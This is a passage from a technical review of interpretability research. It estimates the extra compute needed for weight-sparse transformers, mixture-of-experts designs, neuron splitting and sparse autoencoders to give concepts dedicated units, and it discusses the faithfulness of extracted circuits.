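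Another obstacle is that the network starts dense and becomes sparse only gradually. If skipping zeros is faster only when fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero, nearly the whole first half of training has to run at dense speed. The table gives rough upper limits on the speed-up for a network that ends with 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero. These limits are for an H100 whose general-purpose part runs at full speed, with all the training time spent multiplying by weights and calculating their changes.

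| Work that stays dense | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| First half of training, and weight changes throughout | 1.5× |
| First half of training only | 2× |
| Weight changes throughout | 3× |
| None | about 60× |

Even perfect software for sparse multiplication would barely lower the multiplier with the training method that Gao and colleagues used, so the method itself has to change. They report that a much faster transition to sparsity gave a similar final loss in some experiments, so the dense first half may be avoidable. They also suggest approximating the search for new connections or spreading it over many steps. Badour and colleagues avoid the dense calculation by working out changes only for existing connections, but the network then needs another way to decide which connections to add.

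Memory is a further problem because Adam, the standard training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight, including those that are currently zero. When Gao and colleagues kept the averages only for the most important weights, training went noticeably worse. They think all of these training problems can be solved, but chose not to solve them because changing their code would have slowed their research.

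### Neurons that never learn anything

Some of the compute goes to neurons that contribute nothing. Gao and colleagues report that their method produces many dead neurons, which have stopped activating. A chip built for dense matrices does as much arithmetic for a dead neuron as for a useful one. To reduce the number of dead neurons, the researchers made every neuron keep at least four nonzero weights. This raised the loss, and they aren't sure they would do it again.

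Sparse training also needed higher learning rates as the networks became sparser, and it was unstable without a limit on the size of each update. The researchers doubt that their method explores the possible patterns of connections efficiently. A better method might find a network with the same number of nonzero weights and a lower loss, which would reduce the multiplier without any change to the hardware.

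Better engineering could plausibly eliminate most of the extra compute caused by dead neurons, dense weight changes and slow transitions. It could reduce, but not eliminate, the compute used to multiply by zeros. Whether training would still take extra compute on an ideal machine depends on how many nonzero weights a well-trained sparse network needs. Existing experiments can't separate that from the difficulty of training.

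### Attempts to lower the cost

The most direct saving so far comes from starting with a dense model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced each weight table in the attention and feed-forward parts of GPT-2 with the product of two sparse tables, then did some further training on the nonzero weights. The converted model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a network they had trained to be sparse from the start. Both had about 27 million nonzero weights. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, while training the sparse network used 2.9 billion.

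This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the original GPT-2, so it shows a saving only for someone who already has a dense model. The networks were also only about 68% sparse, well below the 99.9% at which Gao and colleagues found their smallest circuits. Yan and colleagues also don't assume that the units between their two sparse tables are monosemantic.

Another approach makes only part of the network sparse. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a small model of simple English stories that has a sparse core and a dense output layer. The paper reports that this design loses less capability than making everything sparse, but it doesn't convert the improvement into training compute, so there is no new multiplier.

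The abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, still describes scaling the networks beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable as a challenge, as does *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and nobody has shown that the multiplier stays the same at that size.

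### Are the neurons dedicated?

The multiplier is harder to interpret because the extra compute doesn't produce a fully monosemantic network. Gao and colleagues found that only some neurons and channels have one meaning across all the training data. In circuits for more complex tasks, features are often still spread over several units that also do other things, though much less than in dense models.

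The paper offers two possible explanations for why some superposition remains. A little superposition among small groups of units may be useful even when connections are scarce. Or the networks may be too narrow, since they have thousands of units per layer and sparse autoencoders often have millions. If the second explanation is right, full monosemanticity would require much wider networks, which would raise the compute multiplier further on hardware that computes the zeros.

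Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined individual weights instead of neurons. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for when the weight mattered, such as "the current token is a number". To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied. They counted a rule as good only if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. They checked each rule on ten samples of text not used to write it.

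About 15% of the nonzero weights in a model by Gao and colleagues passed the test, as did about 10% in the sparse story model. The rates were 1.5% in a dense version of the story model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another small dense model. So sparse training makes single weights much easier to explain, but most of the nonzero weights have no simple rule. Some may have a clear function that a short rule can't capture, since the test covers only when a weight matters, not what it does.

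The best amount of sparsity can depend on how interpretability is measured. Gao and colleagues tested whether each unit in a circuit could be reduced to a switch with two settings, which would make its meaning simpler. Larger networks generally had smaller circuits and units that were easier to reduce to switches. But in a network of fixed size, adding nonzero weights made the units easier to reduce and the circuits larger.

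Making a network sparse after training may not simplify it. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined an image classifier after setting 70% or 90% of its weights to zero. Its circuits contained about three and nine times fewer weights, respectively, than those of the dense version. That is roughly the reduction expected if the same fraction of weights had been removed everywhere, so the circuits didn't take up a smaller share of the remaining weights. Among circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour equally well, those in the pruned networks were slightly larger than those in the dense one.

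This raises a question about the 16-fold reduction that Gao and colleagues found, because they also counted nonzero weights. They trained their networks under the constraint, which may lead to simpler computation than removing weights after training. But they matched the sparse and dense networks by loss, so part of the difference could just reflect how many connections each network has.

### Are the circuits faithful?

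A circuit is faithful if it works the same way as the network it came from. Gao and colleagues checked this by removing each circuit from the full network, which severely damaged performance on the task. They acknowledge that their circuits don't pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. In part of that test, supposedly irrelevant units take values from other inputs instead of staying fixed at their average.

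A later replication on short English stories found more serious problems. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, and the circuits again looked easy to understand. But the search could also find circuits for a nonsense task. The ordinary task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. A circuit of about 30 units got more than 95% of these right, compared with about ten units for a similar loss on the ordinary task. Training would not have taught the original model the nonsense task, so the search had built a new mechanism from parts that served other purposes.

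Circuits for real tasks could differ from the original network too. In one case, an attention head focused on the name in the full network but gave equal weight to every token in the circuit. The circuit still worked because the remaining units responded almost only to names. In other cases, the same unit had different meanings in the circuit and the full network.

The clearest test involved sentences with two names, in which the final pronoun had to match the first. The search used only sentences in which one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full network gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero. Those circuits were relying on the second name, which can't have been how the full network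 solved the task. Whether the search produced such a circuit depended on its random starting point.

The replication set removed units to zero rather than to their average because this usually gave smaller circuits. Using the average might have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 units for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. Another researcher reported similar problems with a different method. When a search can remove many units completely, it can choose ones whose effects cancel, which makes almost any result possible. He proposes removing random or deliberately unfavourable combinations of units, so that the search can't rely on one convenient combination.

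Yan and colleagues found a related problem in their own sparse network. On two of four tasks, removing the circuit had almost no effect or even improved performance, so the network didn't depend on it. Since that network was only 68% sparse, the result may not apply to much sparser ones.

According to the replication, the criticism applies to the search for circuits, not to sparse training. Training the networks takes the same compute whether or not the circuits are faithful. But circuit size is the main evidence that these networks are less entangled than dense ones, so until a more reliable search confirms the difference, it remains uncertain how much separation the extra compute produces.

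## Can other sparse designs give concepts their own neurons at the same compute?

Weight-sparse networks take so much compute partly because chips still multiply by the zeros that represent missing connections. A network could instead avoid wasted arithmetic by skipping whole neurons when an input doesn't need them. Elhage and colleagues argue that this would weaken the case for sharing neurons between concepts, because that case depends on the network computing every neuron for every input.

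### Paying only for neurons that fire

Suppose five features are each independently active on 1% of tokens. In one design they share a single neuron, and in another each has its own. Every neuron reads 4,096 numbers and writes to 4,096, so running one takes about 16,400 operations. The shared neuron fires on 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of tokens. The dedicated neurons fire on 1% each, so an average of 0.05 of them fire per token.

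| Operations per token if the machine computes | One shared neuron | Five dedicated neurons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron in full | 16,400 | 81,900 | 5 |
| Every neuron's input sum, but outputs only for those that fire | 8,600 | 41,400 | 4.8 |
| Only the neurons that fire | 800 | 820 | 1.02 |

If the machine computes only the neurons that fire, dedicated neurons take 2% more arithmetic than a shared one. The difference comes from the roughly one token in a thousand on which two or more of the features are active. Those are also the tokens on which the shared neuron's features interfere.

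The example makes sharing look better than it usually is, because superposition usually spreads each feature over several neurons. In the small network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained, each input activated five to seven shared neurons, whereas a dedicated design would run one. In preliminary comparisons by Elhage and colleagues, superposition also reduced the loss less than dedicated neurons did, relative to how often neurons fired, though the difference vanished in the limit.

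A neuron's activation depends on its input sum, and computing that sum is half the work. A machine that computes every sum and skips only the outputs of silent neurons still uses 4.8 times as much compute on the dedicated design. For dedicated neurons to take little compute, the machine has to predict which ones will fire without computing their input sums.

### What choosing the neurons costs

A mixture of experts makes this prediction for whole blocks of neurons, called experts. A small component, the router, scores each expert for the current token, and only the highest-scoring experts run. If each expert has 1,000 neurons of the size in the example, the router has one weight for every 2,000 in the experts, so choosing takes very little arithmetic. If each expert has only one neuron, the router has one weight for every two in the experts. The router uses all its weights on every token,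 so choosing individual neurons takes as much arithmetic as computing every neuron's input sum.

Experts therefore need to be fairly large, so a token that needs one neuron also runs many others. This leaves some incentive for features to share neurons. Qwen3-30B-A3B is one of the sparsest of the open language models that *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) examines. It runs about 6% of its experts on each token, so the average expert runs on about 60 tokens in 1,000. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000, and its expert always runs when it is. The feature is then active on about 1.7% of the tokens that the expert processes. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, sharing was better whenever features were active on less than about a third of inputs. For the feature to reach that level, its expert would have to run on at most about three tokens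 in 1,000.

Idle experts also take up memory. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed half of the expert neurons from six models. GPU memory use fell by 36% to 43%, so the full set of expert neurons must have taken up most of the memory. Large models spread their experts over many chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back.

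The router also has to spread work evenly across the chips, so developers usually add a training penalty for uneven use of experts. This penalty discourages giving a rare concept its own expert, because that expert would be idle most of the time.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might explain why mixtures of experts hadn't been more successful, because dense networks already take advantage of features being rare by having them share neurons. Mixtures of experts have since become the dominant design for large language models. Elhage and colleagues also predicted that mixtures of experts should have less superposition than dense networks, and researchers have now tested this.

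### Small models with known features

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) added a router to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Each expert compresses a list of features into a few dimensions and then reconstructs the list. The model combines the outputs of the experts that run.

They compared a dense model with 20 dimensions for 100 equally important features to three mixtures of experts that also had 20 dimensions in total. One had four experts with five dimensions each, another had ten with two, and the last had twenty with one. The dense model represented the most features per dimension, and this number fell as the experts became smaller and more numerous, so the mixtures did have less superposition.

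However, the dense model had a lower loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The mixture-of-experts models thus performed slightly worse in this comparison, although the abstract suggests that such models may become more interpretable "without sacrificing performance".

The comparison also holds memory equal, not arithmetic. The mixtures used only four or five of their 20 dimensions on each input, so apart from routing they did about a quarter as much arithmetic as the dense model. In a second experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues added experts while keeping the number of dimensions in use fixed. In these tiny models, with two or three features and one or two dimensions in use, adding experts lowered the average loss and usually reduced superposition, though the results were less stable. This experiment is closer to a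 comparison at equal compute, and the mixtures did better in it, but they needed more memory.

Neither experiment tests whether each neuron represents only one concept. Chaudhari and colleagues say that by "more monosemantic" they mean less superposition, and neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

Most features in a larger version of the toy model still shared dimensions, even when sharing was measured by overlap. The researchers trained 100 models, each with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions. With ordinary starting weights, experts represented an average of about 0.7 features without substantial overlap, and 461 of the 1,000 experts had none. When the router initially assigned a group of features to each expert, the average rose to about one.

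Chaudhari and colleagues also describe a mixture of experts that would avoid superposition completely. It has one expert for every combination of features that can be active together, and the router picks the matching one. With 100 features and five active at a time, this takes about 75 million experts, because only one expert runs per input and each has to handle a whole combination by itself.

### Experts in real language models

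Herbst and colleagues tested the prediction in 12 language models, some dense and some mixtures of experts. They chose 58 concepts from grammar, code, ordinary text and LaTeX, a language for formatting scientific documents. They trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the activations of one to 64 neurons. If a single neuron is enough, that neuron tracks the concept closely. They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that the classifier finds, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

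Neurons in experts scored higher than neurons in dense models that use a similar number of parameters per token. The gap was largest for single neurons, where the mixtures often scored close to 1. Mixtures that ran a smaller share of their experts on each token also tended to score higher. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The advantage could have come from having more total parameters. To check this, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, with the dense model OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion. OLMoE's single neurons still tracked the concepts better, so size is an unlikely explanation, though the two models may differ in ways other than routing.

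Several features of the test favour mixtures of experts. The researchers tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. They did this deliberately, since the router is part of the model, but it makes the task easier because the router has already removed many of the tokens that could activate a neuron without containing the concept. Routing may also have unbalanced the examples, which started with equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert contain the concept, a classifier that always answers yes has an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron's activation, compared with 0.67 on balanced examples.

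They also reported the score from the best layer for each concept and, for mixture-of-experts models, from the best expert in that layer. OLMoE has 64 experts in each layer, so its score is the best of many more candidates than a dense model's.

The test shows whether some neuron detects a concept well, but not whether that neuron responds only to that concept. A neuron that detects closing brackets in LaTeX could also respond to Korean names, and this wouldn't show up in the test if none of the examples contained Korean names. The 58 concepts are also fairly common, whereas superposition should be strongest among rare features. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts are fully monosemantic.

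They also used a language model to help write short descriptions of whole experts. Most descriptions were accurate enough to predict when an expert was active, with F1 scores above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE closes LaTeX brackets, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran. But the neurons within an expert that has a narrow job may still handle the parts of that job jointly.

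Zhou and colleagues found less clear boundaries between experts. They measured how much each neuron contributed to the output on nine groups of text, such as code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, and selected the top 6.25% for each group. Two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%. Neurons therefore specialise by subject, but they lie in experts that are used for several subjects, and on average only 28% to 40% of a group's top neurons were exclusive to it.

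This is weak evidence of polysemanticity, since a neuron that matters for both code and mathematics may represent a single concept that is useful in both. It does show that the idea of a German expert that runs only on German text is too simple. Zhou and colleagues didn't include dense models, so their results can't show whether routing makes neurons more specialised.

None of this shows how much more compute a model would need to give each concept its own neurons. Developers already use mixtures of experts because they perform well for their compute, so any reduction in how many concepts share a neuron takes no extra compute. But nobody has measured how much sharing remains in these models, or how much more compute it would take to remove it.

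### Mixtures of experts built for interpretability

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a model designed to increase the separation. The design relies on the fact that a mixture of experts is mathematically equivalent to one very wide feed-forward block. For example, a layer that has eight experts with 2,000 neurons each, and runs two of them per token, is equivalent to a block of 16,000 neurons in which at least 12,000 are zero for any given token.

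To test whether wide, sparse blocks have clearer neurons, they trained small transformers on transcripts of chess games. Chess provides a list of known concepts, because the transcript determines the position of every piece. For each property of the board, they found the neuron that predicted it best, then averaged those neurons' F1 scores.

A model with 8,192 neurons per block scored 0.53, while one with 2,048 scored 0.45, even after a sparse autoencoder trained on it brought the total number of parameters to a similar level. Adding neurons to the blocks raised the score more efficiently than enlarging the whole model. Sparser activations usually helped too, but the sparsest setting wasn't always best.

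This comparison matches parameters, not training compute or loss. In a dense network, quadrupling the number of neurons quadruples the feed-forward arithmetic, so Yang and colleagues turned to mixtures of experts. Unlike an ordinary mixture, their design, MoE-X, uses the ReLU in its experts, which sets many activations to exactly zero, and its router selects for experts predicted to have few active neurons.

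Counting the active neurons would require running every expert, so the router estimates the number from the average and spread of each expert's weights. The estimate treats the weights as random draws from a normal distribution, which is an awkward assumption for neurons that are supposed to have learned specific concepts. An expert may also have few active neurons because it has nothing to contribute, although training can adjust the experts' weights to correct for this.

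Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X performs about as well as dense models on chess, has lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than GPT-2, and is easier to interpret than models with sparse autoencoders. The lower perplexity doesn't by itself give a compute multiplier. Chaudhari and colleagues write that Monet, another model from 2025, greatly increases the number of experts so that researchers can edit its capabilities by controlling which experts run.

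### More neurons with the same number of weights

A network can also have more neurons without a router if each neuron has fewer weights. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) train a small dense network, copy each neuron and divide its incoming connections among the copies, so that each input goes to only one copy. The copies need extra outgoing weights, so the researchers delete the smallest weights until the network has as many as it started with. They then give this network and the original dense one the same amount of additional training.

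They first tested this on a task with known features. The network receives 32 inputs in eight groups of four, called clauses, and must detect whether all four inputs are on in at least one clause. A single neuron can detect a clause if it has four positive weights and a bias negative enough that it activates only when all four inputs are on. A dense network with eight neurons could use one per clause, but after training it was only 78.7% accurate, and several clauses had no neuron that clearly represented them. When the researchers split each neuron in two and kept each clause's inputs together, accuracy rose to 99.4%. Splitting the inputs at random gave 88.7%.

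Random splits do worse because they can separate a clause's inputs. When a neuron is split into two copies, all four of a given clause's inputs go to the same copy only about 10% of the time. With eight original neurons, there is roughly a 43% chance that no copy receives all four.

Kong and colleagues analyse this tradeoff for random connections. Splitting each neuron in two reduces the number of collisions, in which one neuron receives all the inputs of two clauses, by a factor of about 128. But their formula requires about 41 original neurons for a 95% chance that, for every clause, at least one of the resulting neurons receives all its inputs. If each clause had 20 inputs instead of four, it would require more than two million. Random splitting therefore suits features that depend on only a few inputs.

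The gains were largest when many clauses shared few neurons, but with eight neurons they levelled off beyond about 16 clauses. Kong and colleagues also measured capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies. With eight clauses and eight original neurons, average capacity rose from about 0.49 before splitting to 0.87 with clause-aware splits and 0.86 with random ones. The two kinds of split reduced interference almost equally, so the lower accuracy of random splits probably comes from breaking up clauses.

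Nobody knows the true features for image classifiers, so Kong and colleagues grouped inputs that had similar weights in the dense network and compared these groups with random ones. In one experiment, the classifier's inputs were fixed descriptions of images from CLIP, an image network from OpenAI. In another, the classifier was trained together with a convolutional network, a common design for processing images. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories.

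| Source of inputs | Original neurons | Dense | Grouped split | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4 | 32.7 | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| CLIP | 8 | 57.8 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| CLIP | 32 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 77.1 |
| CLIP | 128 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.3 |
| Convolutional network | 8 | 1.0 | 42.3 | 14.9 |
| Convolutional network | 16 | 13.8 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
| Convolutional network | 128 | 59.7 | 59.8 | 59.9 |

Random splits usually did as well as grouped ones, except in the narrowest convolutional classifiers. With eight neurons, the dense network failed to train, and its accuracy of 1% was no better than guessing among 100 categories, but the split network did learn. The gains from splitting nearly disappeared once the dense classifier had enough neurons, though they persisted in larger networks when the task had more categories. With 25 neurons, random splitting added 0.15 percentage points of accuracy for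 40 categories and 0.9 for 100.

Extra neurons alone don't explain the gains. As a control, Kong and colleagues gave the copies random connections that could overlap. With 32 original neurons, this network was 76.0% accurate, slightly below the dense one, while the network with separate connections reached 77.1%. The researchers also found that the neurons' weights became less similar, but they didn't test whether the neurons in the image classifiers had only one meaning.

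### Is less sharing the reason that width helps?

An earlier experiment by Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are Wider Nets Better Given the Same Number of Parameters?*, suggests that part of the benefit has another cause. They widened ResNet-18, an image classifier, and removed random connections before training to keep it at 11.7 million weights. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy rose from 68.0% at the original width to 70.7% at nearly three times that width. A dense network of that larger width, with almost eight times as many weights, reached 70.9%. At four times the original width, the sparse network's accuracy fell to 70.5%. Golubeva and colleagues attribute such declines to extreme sparsity making training harder.

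Wider, sparser networks also did better on handwritten digits when the researchers removed the activation function, which made the hidden layer linear. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, linear networks never stored more features than they had dimensions, so reduced superposition seems unlikely to explain this improvement. Golubeva and colleagues propose instead that a wide, sparse network behaves more like an infinitely wide one. Both this similarity and reduced superposition may contribute to the gains that Kong and colleagues found.

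### Equal weights don't mean equal training time

The earlier feed-forward block has 4,000 neurons and needs about 16 million operations per token. If we split each neuron into four without adding weights, the block has 16,000 neurons, and three quarters of its possible connections are missing. A chip that multiplies by zero for each missing connection performs 64 million operations per token, so training takes four times as much arithmetic even though the number of weights hasn't changed. The block also has four times as many activations to store during training.

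On an ordinary chip, splitting neurons improves accuracy too little to justify the extra arithmetic. In the CLIP experiment, splitting each of 32 neurons into four gave about the same accuracy as a dense classifier with 1.2 times as many weights. The split network needs four times the arithmetic of the original, whereas the larger dense classifier needs only 1.2 times. To break even, the chip would have to skip at least 70% of the split network's multiplications.

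Kong and colleagues argue that modern chips spend much of their time moving weights from memory, so arithmetic is often not what limits speed. A split network has no more weights to move, though it also has to move a little information about where each one belongs. They acknowledge that the actual speed depends on software for sparse multiplication and on extra activations.

Splitting each neuron in two is more promising because it suits the regular pattern of zeros that recent Nvidia chips can skip. When Kong and colleagues tested this pattern on the CLIP task with eight original neurons, accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 61.9% for unrestricted random splits and 53.9% for the dense network. If the chip skips every zero, the split network needs about as much arithmetic as the original. *SlideSparse* measured speeds close to this ideal only when the chip processed thousands of tokens at once.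 Training also passes error signals backwards through the same weights, so the zeros would have to fit the pattern in that direction too.

Kong and colleagues haven't tried any of this on a transformer. If each neuron in a language model responds to dozens of concepts, two copies per neuron would also separate few of them.

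## Is it cheaper to separate the concepts after training?

Researchers can also train an ordinary dense model and work out afterwards which concepts its activations contain. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a few active units out of a very large set. The original model keeps its shared neurons and whatever compute they save, so the only extra compute is for training and running the autoencoder.

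### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let *h* be the list of *m* activations at one place in the model, and let *n* be the number of units in the autoencoder, with *n* much larger than *m*. The standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, has two steps:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h-b)+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b$$

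The encoder gives each unit an activation, $z_i$. The decoder multiplies each unit's direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, by that activation and adds up the results. The directions together form a dictionary. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term of the autoencoder's loss measures how badly it reconstructs the activations, and the second pushes most units to zero. Training uses no labels for the concepts. Researchers hope that if the model stores its features as overlapping directions, each unit will learn the direction of one feature.

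The penalty in the second term also shrinks the activations of units that should be active. Gao and colleagues avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest activations for each token.

Suppose a dictionary has a million units and its input is a list of 4,096 numbers. It has the same shape and the same 8.2 billion weights as a feed-forward block with a million dedicated neurons. The encoder has to score every unit on every token, which takes about 8.2 billion operations. If 100 units are active, the decoder needs only about 820,000.

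Ordinary dense training would take six calculations per token, each as large as the encoder's forward pass, for a total of about 49 billion operations. Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips inactive units wherever possible. In theory, this leaves only the encoder's forward pass dense and cuts computation by up to a factor of six. They also suggest adding a router like those in mixture-of-experts models, so that the encoder wouldn't have to score every unit.

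The table compares such dictionaries with an 8-billion-parameter language model that has 32 blocks and was trained on a trillion tokens. The assumed setup is three dictionaries per block, each trained on 16 billion tokens of activations.

| Task | Operations | Share of the model's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training the language model | 4.8 × 10²² | 100% |
| Running it once to collect activations | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.5% |
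| Training one dictionary | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.3% |
| Training all 96 dictionaries | 1.3 × 10²² | 26% |
| Training all 96 without skipping inactive units | 7.5 × 10²² | 157% |

A single dictionary takes very little compute compared with the model, but a full set of dictionaries takes a lot, even with efficient software and only a million units per dictionary.

### The largest dictionaries so far

Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million units on 40 billion tokens of activations from one layer of GPT-4. A dictionary of this size has 32 billion weights for every 1,000 dimensions in the layer's width. The team had to split the dictionary into 512 parts and didn't have enough compute to train it until it stopped improving.

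In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million units on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 units were active on an average token, and each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 12 million units were in use. The other 65% were dead, meaning they didn't activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

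Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of units die when they did nothing to prevent it. They reduced this to 7% in the GPT-4 dictionary, partly by training dead units to reconstruct what the active ones did not. This extra training added about 10% to the compute.

Each of these dictionaries covers one layer. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of two open models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a few layers of the 27B version. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million units in total. Training took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

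Moving the data was also a problem. Eight billion tokens of activations from one place in the 9B model take up about 100 tebibytes (around 110 trillion bytes), and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes, roughly 200 times as much. Training one dictionary at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk. Storing the activations was still at least ten times cheaper than running the language model again for each new dictionary. The computation for a medium-sized dictionary was modest by comparison: based on the step time that Lieberum and colleagues report, training one with 131,000 units took about a day on eight of Google's older TPU chips.

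According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Google's Gemma Scope 2, released in 2025, extends the approach to the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders as well as autoencoders. A transcoder is also a wide, sparse network, but it predicts the output of a block of the model from the block's input, so it approximates a computation instead of describing a stored state.

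### What would a complete dictionary cost?

In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), which announced the Claude 3 Sonnet results, Anthropic wrote that the dictionaries contained only a small subset of the model's concepts. It called finding a full set with its current methods "cost-prohibitive" because doing so would take vastly more compute than training the model. A longer quotation in DailyAI shows that Anthropic meant all the features in all the layers, and thought it was probably "orders of magnitude short" of that.

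Anthropic's statement is a judgement about the methods of 2024 and doesn't include a number. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) also gives only a rough estimate. It suggests that fully mapping the concepts in a leading model may take billions or trillions of units.

Gao and colleagues' measurements show why the bill rises so steeply. They fitted a formula for the reconstruction error of GPT-4 dictionaries, as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation. With 32 active units, it works out to about

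$$L(n)\approx 0.20+1.49\,n^{-0.163}$$

At 16 million units, the error is about 0.30, and adding more units could remove 0.10 of it. Removing half of that 0.10 would take about 70 times as many units, or a little over a billion. Larger dictionaries also need more training data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of units, so total compute grows roughly as $n^{1.65}$. Seventy times as many units would therefore take about 1,100 times the compute.

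This extrapolation goes far beyond the sizes tested and may be too low. Gao and colleagues point out that the token trend can't continue indefinitely, because each unit would learn from fewer and fewer examples. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

### What gets lost when the dictionary replaces the activations

A dictionary's reconstruction, $\hat h$, can replace *h* in the language model. If the dictionary has captured everything that matters, the model should predict text as well as before.

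OpenAI reports that inserting the 16-million-unit dictionary into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

A more common measure gives the same dictionary a score of 98.2%, where 0% is the loss with all activations at that layer set to zero and 100% is the original loss. Zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. A language model's loss also falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small increase in loss can undo a large share of the training.

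Taken at face value, the combined system needs ten times as much compute to reach the same loss, before counting the dictionary's own training. At least part of that gap comes from flaws in this dictionary, since a perfect one would return the original activations exactly and leave the loss unchanged. The figure therefore doesn't show that separating concepts requires ten times the compute.

The autoencoder was too small and not fully trained, and it had to use the same number of units for every token, which Gao and colleagues think is probably not optimal. GPT-4's later layers had also learned to work with the original activations, not reconstructions, so letting them adapt might recover some of the loss.

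The training objective also causes errors, because it rewards a dictionary for reconstructing large variations in the activations even if they don't affect the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary dictionary used 593 units to represent a direction that had almost no effect on the model's behaviour, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two.

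Some of the error might remain no matter how good the training is. In the formula for GPT-4, 0.20 is the error that would remain even with unlimited units. Engels and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B. By their fit, going from 16,000 to a million units reduces the unexplained variance from about 31% to 22%, and adding more units would never bring it below 19%.

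Nobody has established what this remainder is. It could be noise, or information that the model doesn't store as a sparse set of directions. It could also come from the encoder, which takes a single weighted sum per unit and so can't remove interference as well as the readouts from compressed sensing, which use more compute. Both floors are extrapolations for one kind of dictionary, so a different method might get below them.

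The GPT-4 figure could also make separation look better than it is. The dictionary was applied to only one layer, and every other layer still computed with shared neurons. A system that used separated units in every layer would accumulate errors across them.

Transcoders come closer to testing this. Ameisen and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Shi and colleagues, used 10 million transcoder units to imitate the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model. When they traced how the input influenced the output, 39% of the influence, weighted by strength, still passed through terms representing the transcoder's errors. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied such methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku and judged that they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

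### Why a dictionary's size isn't a feature count

The number of units doesn't measure how many features the model has. The figure of 34 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, comes from a number that Templeton and colleagues chose before training, and it includes about 22 million dead units. Subtracting those doesn't give a reliable count either, because a unit for a concept that comes up once in 100 million tokens would usually be classed as dead too.

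A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several units. The split can reflect real distinctions in the model, but it can also happen when there are none. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on artificial data that contained only two features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed units scored better on the training objective than the best two-unit dictionary.

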